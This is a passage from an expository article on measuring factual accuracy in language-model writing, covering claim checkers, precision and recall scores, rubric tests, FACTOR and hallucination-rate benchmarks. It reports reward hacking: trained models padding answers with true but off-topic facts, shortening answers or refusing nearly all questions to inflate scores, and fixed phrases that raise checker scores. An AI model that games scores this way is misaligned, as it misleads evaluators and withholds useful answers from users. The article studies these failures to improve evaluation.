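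The researchers tested six automatic measures, most of which give a score between 0 and 1. Replacing a summary with one of these phrases raised the average score by more than 0.2 on four of the measures, all based on smaller models trained for this kind of comparison. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's actual errors. In one example, which they chose because the effect was large, adding a phrase to a statement that water has "structural memory" raised its score from 0.005 to 0.49 on a measure called MiniCheck.

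The phrases barely changed the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to give a score directly. That favors large general models as judges, despite their tendency to answer from memory. The phrases should also have less effect on a checker that extracts claims first, because a good extractor would discard them before they reached the judge.

Two studies from 2026 found models padding responses with true but off-topic facts, which can raise their scores even if the judge makes no mistakes. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore to reward a model during training. In an early experiment, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details about him were available, and then wrote a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The response had high precision and plenty of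 detail, but hardly any of it was about Wildes.

Amatya and colleagues saw the same thing when they reproduced the method. When they asked their model about the garden designer Diego Suarez, it output a disclaimer that it had no information, followed by an explanation that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. The response scored 0.93 for factuality, out of a maximum just under 1. A relevance filter would catch such padding. These results don't show whether fixed phrases like "the document discusses" would still mislead newer judges.

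### Cost and speed

A response of a few paragraphs contains roughly 30 claims, so a test with 3,000 responses needs about 90,000 verdicts. Braslavski and colleagues took 36 hours to check that many claims from one model on a single Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. That is about 43 seconds per response, not counting the time to collect the Wikipedia pages.

Web search adds a step for every claim. *VeriFastScore* gives the example of a response with 14 sentences and 23 claims. The original VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge the claims, which takes about 100 seconds. Commercial models can also be expensive. Song and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the fixed instructions in two of SAFE's prompts cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, not counting the claims themselves.

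Long waits are a particular problem in training, where the software has to score each new response before the model can learn from it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rebuilt VeriScore to send its requests in parallel to many copies of a model, which cut the average time to score a response from 2 minutes to under 5 seconds. The amount of checking stays the same, so the faster version needs much more hardware at once.

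Other developers reduce the number of searches and model calls. *VeriFastScore* searches once per sentence instead of once per claim. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on VeriScore's output then takes the response and all the search results, and lists and labels all the claims in one pass. Average time fell from 104 seconds to 23, a speedup of about 4.5 times, though the paper reports 6.6.

The faster model reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label, gave 18% the opposite label and missed 15%. Its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual responses and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 models. Errors on single claims partly cancel out in an average, so the method is better suited to ranking models than to identifying which sentence is wrong. The faster model was trained on VeriScore's labels, so it may also repeat VeriScore's mistakes.

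FaStFact saves time by skipping some searches. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which uses it to check summaries, FaStFact accepts the model's verdict on a claim without looking for evidence if the model's confidence is above 0.995. A second stage retrieves full web pages for the remaining claims. *ElementCheck* compared the cost and accuracy of several methods, all using GPT-4o-mini.

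| Method | Model calls per response | Searches per response | Sentences with a verdict | Balanced accuracy on those sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 125 | 94 | 96% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 45 | 34 | 74% | 64.5% |
| FaStFact | 23 | 5 | 44% | 59.1% |
| *ElementCheck* | 26 | 21 | 81% | 64.8% |

FaStFact was the cheapest, but it reached a verdict on fewer than half of the sentences and was less accurate than VeriScore on those. SAFE, the most expensive, was barely better than guessing. This comparison comes from a competing method's paper. FaStFact's results also depended heavily on the model running it. With GPT-5.1, it reached a verdict on 74% of sentences, compared with 56% for VeriScore, at nearly the same accuracy.

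A smaller model can also handle the easy cases. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, a small model compares each claim with the retrieved passages. If the model is more than 99% confident that the passages support the claim, the software accepts it. Otherwise, a large model decides. Unlike FaStFact's shortcut, this method always uses evidence, but the small model belongs to a family that Ramprasad and Wallace found easy to mislead. *EAVer* (2026) trains one model to manage the whole process, including grouping related claims, deciding when to search and reusing evidence from earlier searches.

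Skipping searches is riskier for rare facts than for common ones. An overconfident judge would label a claim about an obscure river without looking for evidence, though its information about the river may be no better than that of the model it is checking. A well-calibrated judge would have low confidence in its label and would search, so the option to skip would save little time.

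## Precision, recall and the gain from saying less

Factual precision carries no penalty for leaving things out, so a model can often raise it by writing less. If a response has T claims, S of them supported, adding a claim with probability p of being supported changes the expected precision from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1), which is higher only if p is greater than S/T. For example, three claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 of being supported have an expected precision of 83%. Dropping the last claim raises it to 94.5%, and keeping only the first raises it to 99%. Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model could score higher by stating fewer facts.

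The comparison of five training methods by Amatya and colleagues includes an extreme case. One method, FAITH, trains the model on short questions whose reference answers are only a few words long. After this training, the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 and contained 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. Yet FAITH had the highest precision of the six models on biographies, at 37% compared with 35% for the untrained model.

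Deleting claims after the model has written them also raises precision. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks a response and then has a language model rewrite it, correcting false claims and dropping those the evidence can't settle. With Llama-3.3-70B, precision on answers to everyday questions rose from 78% to 97%. But when people reviewed 30 of the corrections, they found that only 61% of the originally correct claims survived intact and 28% were lost. Precision doesn't measure this loss because it counts only the claims that remain.

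### Refusals

Declining a prompt altogether has the same effect on a larger scale, because FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. If refusals counted as zero precision, ChatGPT's score in the 2023 study would fall from 58.3% to 50.0% and PerplexityAI's from 71.5% to 64.9%, while InstructGPT, which almost never refused, would stay at about 42%. ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT would shrink from 16 points to 8.

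Giving a refusal a score of zero isn't obviously fairer. The refusal then scores the same as a biography in which every claim is false, and lower than one with a single true claim among ten, so a model trying to maximize its score should always guess.

A score that ignores refusals can also rest on very few answers. The paper on KnowRL, another of the five methods, reports accuracy only over the questions the model attempts. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 SimpleQA questions and largely confirmed the published improvement, with accuracy rising from 2.0% to 5.7%. However, the share of questions the model declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine in 449 attempts to two in 35.

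The change may still have been good for users, who would have received 33 wrong answers instead of 440. But the higher accuracy doesn't mean the model knew more, and a reader who saw only that figure would probably assume it did.

KnowRL's training reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that answers correctly with probability p scores 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up refusing about 97% or more of the questions. A run that followed the published recipe, with a preliminary stage of worked examples and a low learning rate, kept refusals at about 0.2%. The incentive to refuse was the same in all of these runs, so the reward alone doesn't determine how a model will behave.

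Evaluators also have to decide how to treat a response with no checkable claims. On a set of general questions, FAITH averaged 0.1 claims per response. Its precision was 10% when responses without claims counted as zero and 78% when evaluators excluded them.

### A target number of facts

The most common remedy is a recall target, K, which penalizes responses with too few supported claims. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give the formulas, which come from the 2024 work on SAFE:

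P = S/T

R = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R). It is low if either is low, and zero if the response has no supported claims.

Suppose response A has 10 claims, all supported, and response B has 60 claims, of which 48 are supported.

| | Precision | Recall at K = 50 | F1@50 | Recall at K = 10 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
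| Response B | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

B wins easily if the target K is 50 and loses if it is 10. The ranking changes between K = 12 and K = 13, so an evaluator can choose K to favor whichever response they prefer.

The target also determines when guessing pays. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

and adding a claim raises the expected score if its probability of being supported is greater than S/(T + K), which is half the current F1@K. For response B at K = 50, the threshold is 48/110, or 44%. A claim that is more likely to fail the check than to pass it can therefore be worth adding. Once a response reaches the target, recall can't rise any further, and only claims that are more certain than the average help. F1@K thus rewards guessing below the target and caution above it.

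With a high target, the threshold can be very low. FactAlign, also among the five methods, trains a model toward responses with a high F1@100. Its starting model, Llama-3-8B, averaged about 31 supported claims out of 46, so a further claim would raise the score if it had more than about a 21% chance of being right. But when Amatya and colleagues tested the released FactAlign model, supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per response and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. When they retrained a much smaller model, Gemma-2B, themselves, it packed more claims into each sentence, unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and F1@100 fell from 0.428 to 0.401. They had left out part of the original training data, so the incentive to guess may not be the cause.

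K is usually set to the median claim count, which isn't based on how much a good answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* argues that the right number depends on the question and how much detail the user wants. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call K "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead.

A more basic limitation is that this kind of recall counts correct facts regardless of which ones they are. In the earlier invented example, Model A made 22 claims per biography, of which 18.7 were correct. With a target of 18, its F1@K is 0.92. If it dropped every claim about a rare slot, it would have 17.1 correct claims out of 18, and its F1@K would rise to 0.95. Common facts can count toward the whole target, so the measure discourages short answers without encouraging a model to state facts that are hard to know.

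### Measures that name the facts

To find out which facts are missing, an evaluator needs a list of what a good answer should contain. *Beyond Precision*, from April 2026, builds this list from Wikipedia pages for biographies and from pages retrieved through Google for the more general LongFact questions. A language model extracts facts from the pages, with instructions to prefer specific or unusual facts to general statements, and its software merges duplicates.

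A judge model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The software rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1 and adds them to get the fact's importance. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the response covers divided by the total importance of all facts on the list. If the list has three facts with importances of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and the response covers only the first, plain recall is 33% and weighted recall is 50%.

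In a test of six models from 2024 and 2025, plain recall was between 3% and 11% on biographies and between 30% and 44% on LongFact. The paper concludes that models generally do much better on precision than on recall. That was true of all six on biographies, but three had higher recall than precision on LongFact. The models also covered the few most important facts more reliably than the whole list.

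The biography results look doubtful because precision was so low. GPT-4o-mini scored 13%, although Zhao and colleagues found over 90% for the larger GPT-4o on the same 183 people. The retrieved documents probably confirmed only a fraction of the true claims. If so, a list of about 11 facts from those documents is a poor guide to what a biography should contain.

A search engine, an extractor and a judge model now choose the facts, instead of the model under test as in a sampled evaluation. Omitting a rare fact can now count against a model, but only if a retrieved page mentions that fact. The salience ratings then tend to favor well-known facts again, since a fact that few people would think to mention is likely to score low.

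Even with a good list, it can be hard to tell whether a response covers a given fact. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives the example of a question about influential European film directors. A response may refer to Federico Fellini only by a nickname, so a search for his name would miss him. Another may mention a "Bergman Jr.", which a search for "Bergman" would wrongly count as Ingmar Bergman.

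The software splits the response into facts and picks out those whose wording resembles a reference fact. A judge model checks whether any of these, alone or together, imply the reference fact. If not, the software looks for facts with a similar meaning, and the judge model checks those.

Ardestani and colleagues tested this on lists from existing datasets. In QAMPARI, where a question has 13 correct answers on average, the method identified covered facts with an F1 of 0.86. The same judge model got 0.52 when it received both complete lists in a single prompt, partly because it often matched a reference fact to itself. On longer, less structured answers from ExpertQA, the method got 0.53 and the single prompt got 0.42. The correct labels in these tests came from another language model, which they selected after comparing it with their own judgments on 160 pairs of facts.

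On the QAMPARI questions, 58% of the 5,687 reference facts had no match in GPT-4o's answers according to any of the methods compared. These omissions are more serious than those in a short biography, because the questions ask for complete lists. QAMPARI's reference answers come from Wikipedia tables and databases, so no language model chose them. ExpertQA's reference answers, in contrast, are based on the output of GPT models. Annotators judged whether each claim was correct and relevant, but the list could not include a fact that the GPT models had not mentioned.

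A plain list doesn't suit every question. If a user asks for dishes that use a certain ingredient, a good answer names several, but no particular dish is required. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in GAMUT, a test with 1,813 questions about photographs, most taken with smart glasses. One question, about a photograph of a plate of jollof rice, asks what the dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it. Each question has a rubric, a list of about 15 checks that a judge model applies to the answer. If there are seven acceptable dishes, one check requires the answer to name at least two, and seven less important checks each give credit for one dish. Other checks test whether the answer describes the steps of a process in the right order.

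The checks have three levels of importance, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the total score. Within each level, an answer with m checks met, h partly met, o omitted and c contradicted gets

(m + 0.5h − 2c) / (m + h + o + 2c)

Suppose an answer meets three of six checks and omits the rest, for a score of 0.50. If the model adds a statement that meets a fourth check, the score rises to 0.67. If the statement contradicts the check instead, the score falls to 1/7, or 0.14. The addition raises the expected score only if it has at least a 68% chance of being right, so GAMUT discourages the unlikely guesses that F1@K can reward.

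Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 58.7%. It omitted 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%. It scored 73.7% when the question named the subject, which it otherwise had to recognize in a photograph. Every model omitted far more checks than it contradicted, but contradictions still affected the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 met 45% of the checks and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 52%, yet Claude finished slightly ahead, partly because it contradicted 2.6% of the checks, compared with 5.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

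Gemini 3.1 Pro researched each question on the web and drafted the rubric, which trained annotators then revised over two rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro also ranked first, and its smaller relative Gemini 3 Flash ranked second. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same ranking when it acted as the judge, so Gemini's judging doesn't explain the result. But a rubric drafted by Gemini may still contain more of the facts that Gemini tends to mention. Testing for that would require rubrics drafted by another model or by people working from scratch, not just a different judge.

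GAMUT also doesn't replace precision. A false statement on a matter that no check covers costs nothing, however many of them the answer contains.

### Training a model on the score

Developers also use these measures as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several responses to a prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model can then learn to raise its score without improving the answer.

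Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to prevent this with a reward in three parts:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

The first part is close to precision, and the second rewards detail based on the number of supported claims. W is meant to keep the answer relevant, and is 1 if a judge model prefers the response to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

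They added the relevance term after early experiments in which the model padded its answers. For example, it answered a question about the attorney Leon Wildes with an essay on immigration law. They point out that, in the worst case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article and score well on both precision and detail.

The next table shows the effects of different versions of the reward on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six sets of prompts. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

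| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
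| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's responses more often than not. Adding a reward for detail gave the highest precision in the table, but GPT-4o preferred these responses least often. When the researchers read them, they found true but general statements with little bearing on the question. When a reward for relevance replaced the one for detail, precision was still 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses in 54.4% of comparisons. The researchers present this version, which has no separate reward for detail, as their main result.

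Training on precision alone raised the model's supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, though one might expect it to make the model say less. The likely reason is the 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If every claim is right, one claim scores 1/2, ten score 10/11 and thirty score 30/31, so the formula favors longer answers. Ordinary precision, without the added 1, had the opposite effect in the preliminary stage of training, when the model learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled responses to each prompt. Precision rose by 10.9 points, and supported claims fell by about a quarter.

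A response can gain more from padding than from the relevance bonus. A response with three correct claims, all on topic, gets 3/4 + 0.1 = 0.85 if the judge prefers it. One with 30 correct but off-topic claims gets 30/31 = 0.97 without the bonus. The bonus probably works in practice because training compares responses to the same prompt. When those responses have similar precision, an extra 0.1 can decide which one the model learns from.

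GPT-4o's preferences don't measure accuracy, either. In the same study, GPT-4o preferred QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, to its predecessor Qwen-2.5-32B in 68% of comparisons, although QwQ's precision was 13 points lower. The preference figures can show that training made a model less helpful, but not that it made the model more truthful. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues didn't have people check their results, and they used VeriScore for both training and testing, though with different underlying models.

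### Attempts to reproduce the gains

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this result and those of the four other methods, but could not fully reproduce any of them. When they compared all five methods on the same starting model and tests, the only clear improvements over the untrained model were FAITH's very short biographies and a gain of 0.017 in F1@K for the Meta method, which they call FactGRPO. That gain appeared only after they removed irrelevant claims, and it disappeared when they changed K slightly.

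For FactGRPO, the table compares the published training with the attempt to repeat it in the original setup, so the comparison is much weaker than it sounds.

| | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | about 3,700 | 400 |
| Trained parameters | All | A small add-on |
| Precision, biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Supported claims, biographies | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
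| Precision, general questions | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| Supported claims, general questions | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

With about a tenth of the training, precision rose by roughly a tenth of the published gain or somewhat less, close to what Amatya and colleagues had predicted. Their first run also left out the relevance part of the reward. They restored it for a second run, which supplied the figures for the common comparison, but kept the same 400 steps, training data and add-on. Neither run therefore tests the method as Meta's researchers used it, a limit that Amatya and colleagues acknowledge for the original setup. The published gain still lacks independent confirmation, but this experiment is not much evidence against it.

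The reproduction also found that 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained supported claims that were off topic. For example, when asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the first version of the model described the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa, and the checker accepted roughly 67% of its claims. The average reward rose with the number of off-topic claims in a response.

However, 36% was the lowest figure among the four methods that still wrote long biographies. The untrained model had about 1.4 irrelevant supported claims per biography, and FactGRPO about 1.1. So although padding raises the reward, there is no sign that this short training run made padding more common in biographies. Because the relevance filter makes mistakes, the true share of biographies with off-topic claims is probably lower.

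FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 42% to 23%. Nearly all of the drop came from the preliminary stage, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning changed little afterwards. The drop is harder to attribute to the small training budget because that stage used the 3,000 examples that Meta's researchers had released, although the stage also relied on the small add-on.

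An attempt to reproduce FLAME, the largest of the experiments, found that it reduced helpfulness. FLAME trains a model to prefer responses with higher precision when the prompt asks for facts. Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama-2-70B with FLAME and with ordinary preference training. FLAME's biographies scored 2.6 points higher on FActScore, while the original paper reported an advantage of 5.6 points. A judge model preferred FLAME's answers to general requests in only 38% of comparisons, whereas the original paper reported 51% and concluded that FLAME improved accuracy without reducing helpfulness. The reproduction used substitutes for unreleased components and for the original judge, which was no longer available, and these may account for part of the difference.

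### When the reward is recall

Rewarding recall alone encourages a model to put everything in, the opposite of the omissions that precision alone encourages. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Eat Your Precision*, using Qwen2.5-7B and medical questions. The reward was the weighted share of checks in each question's rubric that the response satisfied. About 90% of the checks in this collection require something to be present, and only about 9% require something to be absent.

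After training, the model satisfied 35.7% of the rubric, up from 22.6%, but its responses were almost four times as long. The share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. GPT-5.4 chose the trained model's responses over the original model's in only 3.1% of comparisons.

Their alternative reward, FORK, combines rubric coverage with a strict form of precision. Software divides the response into sentences, and a judge model decides which sentences help satisfy each check. Each check has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter, while a sentence that alone addresses two checks gets two units. The judge sets a minimum credit for the response, and a sentence below it counts as unnecessary. The judge also decides whether each sentence is factually correct. Precision is the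 share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Average length | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

FORK kept most of the added coverage with much less padding. Its reward combines its two parts with a harmonic mean, as F1@K does. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average instead, precision rose slightly, to 55.3%, but coverage dropped to 26.2%. With a simple average, a model can make up for missing content by being more precise, so it regains part of the benefit of saying less.

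The judge checks correctness without searching for evidence, so a false statement passes if the judge labels it true. FORK's precision also depends on the rubric, which language models wrote. A true and useful fact that the rubric doesn't cover counts against the response just as a false one does. If the rubric omits the rare facts about a topic, training on this reward would train a model to omit them too.

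## Fixing the facts before the model writes

A rubric determines which facts earn credit, but the model still chooses what to write. A fixed-fact evaluation removes that choice, so a rare fact stays in the test even if the model would have left it out. FACTOR, the likelihood test from Muhlgay and colleagues, takes this furthest because the model under test writes nothing.

### How FACTOR works

FACTOR stands for Factual Assessment via Corpus Transformation. It turns a body of text into multiple-choice items in four steps:

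1. The software takes one sentence from each document, skipping headlines and sentences of fewer than ten words. This sentence is the true completion, and all the text before it is the prefix.
2. InstructGPT writes false versions of the sentence. Each type of error has its own prompt, which tells the model to plan a small edit first and then write out the edited sentence.
3. Two smaller models filter the false versions. One estimates the probability that a version contradicts the original, which usually has to exceed 0.6. The other, GPT-2 Small, checks fluency. A version fails if its average log-probability per token is more than 0.2 below the original's.
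4. The software keeps three false versions, each with a different type of error if enough of them pass the filters.

In the Donne example, the true completion is "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985." The table shows how each type of error changes that sentence and how common each type was when people checked a sample of the Wikipedia items.

| Error type | What it changes | Edit to the Donne sentence | Share of false versions |
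|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Who or what is involved | The post becomes that of Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands | 43% |
| Predicate | What happened | "became" turns into "declined the position of" | 25% |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | 1985 turns into 1987 | 24% |
| Coreference | Whom a pronoun refers to | "he" turns into "she" | 4% |
| Link | How events are connected | "After" turns into "Before" | 3% |

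To score a model, the software computes the likelihood of each of the four completions as a continuation of the prefix. If x is the prefix and c is a completion with |c| tokens, its score is the average log-probability per token:

score(c) = log p(c | x) / |c|

The model passes the item if the true completion has the highest of the four scores. FACTOR accuracy is the share of items passed, and random guessing would give 25%.

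Without the division by length, long completions would be at a disadvantage, because each extra token lowers the total likelihood. But the division can also favor a longer completion that the model is less likely to produce. Suppose the true sentence has 10 tokens and a total log-probability of −20, and a false version has 12 tokens and a total of −23. The false version scores higher, at about −1.9 per token compared with −2.0. Small edits limit this problem. The 1985 and 1987 versions of the Donne sentence are identical up to the year, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the probability the model assigns to each year.

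### Datasets and early scores

Muhlgay and colleagues built three datasets and had people check the false versions in 138, 100 and 80 of their items.

| Dataset | Source | Items | False versions: really false | False versions: fluent | False versions: self-consistent | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wikipedia | 2,994 | 97.6% | 94.0% | 87.4% | 58.0% (GPT-NeoX-20B) |
| News-FACTOR | Reuters articles | 1,036 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 68.1% (OPT-66B) |
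| Expert-FACTOR | Long answers to specialist questions | 236 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 83.8% | 55.9% (OPT-30B) |

The false versions are weakest on self-consistency. If one has a couple marrying in 2010 and divorcing in 2009, a model can reject it without knowing either date. More than one in ten false versions had this kind of flaw, so the scores are probably slightly too high as measures of knowledge.

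The 17 models tested had between 110 million and 66 billion parameters, and all are now obsolete. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, and adding retrieved Wikipedia passages improved scores on the Wikipedia items. The ranking of the families depended on the text, with GPT-Neo models leading on Wikipedia and OPT models on news. Expert-FACTOR has only 236 items, so its scores have a standard error of about three percentage points, and small differences between models are unreliable.

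### Why perplexity is a weaker measure

Before FACTOR, researchers who wanted to know how well a model had learned the facts in a body of text often measured its perplexity. Perplexity is the average surprise of a model at a text, expressed as a number of equally likely choices. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

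Perplexity counts every token, and most tokens carry no fact, so a model can lower its perplexity on Wikipedia by learning punctuation and common phrasing without getting any more dates right. Perplexity also leaves out the probabilities of false alternatives. If a model gives "1985" a probability of 5%, its perplexity on the Donne sentence is the same whether it gives "1987" a probability of 1% or 50%. FACTOR counts the first case as knowledge and the second as an error.

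Perplexity and FACTOR scores mostly agree, but Muhlgay and colleagues found exceptions. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had slightly better perplexity than OPT-66B (7.4 versus 7.6) but a lower Wiki-FACTOR score (53.5% versus 57.7%). A gap of four points on nearly 3,000 items is unlikely to be chance, and people who checked the two models' free writing also favored OPT-66B. In another pair, GPT-Neo-2.7B had clearly better perplexity than OPT-2.7B (9.0 versus 10.1) but about the same FACTOR score (46.3% versus 46.6%). That 0.3-point difference is well within the noise, so this pair shows only that a model with better perplexity doesn't always have a better FACTOR score.

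### What FACTOR leaves out

FACTOR takes the facts it tests from a corpus instead of letting the model choose them. Each document supplies one sentence, so a short article about a village counts as much as a long one about a world war. Muhlgay and colleagues see the choice of corpus as an advantage, since a developer can test a model on the subject it will be used for. But the score applies only to that corpus. The method also works best where nearly every sentence states a fact, as in an encyclopedia. With other text, an evaluator would first need a way to find the factual sentences.

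A model can also give the true sentence a higher probability than the false versions without being likely to write it. Suppose a model gives the correct year, 1985, a probability of 10%, 1987 a probability of 8% and 1984 a probability of 20%. If 1984 isn't among the three false versions, which can't cover every mistake a model might make, the model can pass the item. Yet it would write 1984 with greedy decoding, and with random sampling it would write the correct year only one time in ten.

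The test also requires the likelihood the model assigns to a sentence supplied by the evaluator, and many commercial models don't expose this likelihood. It would be of limited use for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the reasoning can change the answer and the supplied sentence is scored without it.

Finally, a published corpus is likely to enter the training data of later models. A model that has trained on the original article may pick the true sentence because its wording was in the training data, while the false versions have never appeared anywhere. None of the models in the 2023 study had trained on the test documents. An evaluator can ensure the same for later models by running the software on newer text, but a recent article may report facts that appear in no earlier document. The model can then succeed only by inferring the answer from the prefix.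 Muhlgay and colleagues suspect that models did this in the 2023 study, because scores were highest on news items and a news story often contains clues to its next sentence.

DoLa (2023) and SH2 (2024), which propose methods meant to make generated text more truthful, use the Wikipedia and news sets to test LLaMA models. BEAR, the ready-made test that Christoph and colleagues used in 2025, also compares likelihoods but has no prefix. It inserts each possible answer into a template such as "The capital of [X] is [Y]" and ranks the resulting sentences.

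The eight models in that study were small and medium versions of four designs, with roughly 200 and 400 million parameters. On facts that appeared in fewer than 1,024 training sentences, each medium version did better than its small counterpart, by 2.4 to 3.7 points. On more common facts, two did better and two did worse. A sampled evaluation, where common facts dominate, might barely have shown the benefit of the larger size.

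### Short questions and guessing

A short question also fixes the fact, and it works with commercial models because it doesn't require likelihoods. The model's only alternative to answering is to decline. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests how well models use that option.

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as software engineering, health and law. Software generated them from authoritative sources and removed or revised ambiguous ones. For example, it revised a question about a contract law case on remoteness of damage to specify that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020. The company also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard enough, so the scores partly reflect what those models didn't know.

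The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A judge model labels each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). If the right answer is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The main measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

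hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. It is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The next table compares two invented models on 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
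| Model C | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6% | 84 |
| Model D | 20 | 20 | 60 | 25% | 50% | 0 |

Model D has the lower hallucination rate, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers, and half of its answers are wrong.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The highest score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Scores have since risen so much that the company removed the questions that had become too easy. The version it introduced in October 2026 has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it than on the old version.

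Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. These figures imply that the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, although only about one in eight of its answers was wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was second in accuracy, and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates on the list, at 4%. The next lowest was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that is unlikely to know many of the answers and must have declined most of the questions.

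A developer can change this rate quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Those figures come from the old question set, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% on the new set doesn't show that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did.

The choice of measure also determines when a model should guess. Under the net score, a right answer adds as much as a wrong one subtracts, so a model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. The company's overall ranking instead gives up to 10 points for accuracy and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. It earns 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate of 12/21, or 10.04 in total. If it then answers one of the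 declined questions correctly, its total falls to 10.00, because the same 12 errors are now divided by 20 instead of 21 and the hallucination rate rises. This loss is tiny, and it occurs only when the hallucination rate (here 57%) is more than about twice the share of questions the model did not answer correctly (here 21%). That is possible only if the model's accuracy is above 50%.

Neither measure captures what happens in open-ended writing, where a model can leave out a birthday without visibly declining.

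### Reading one fact out of free text

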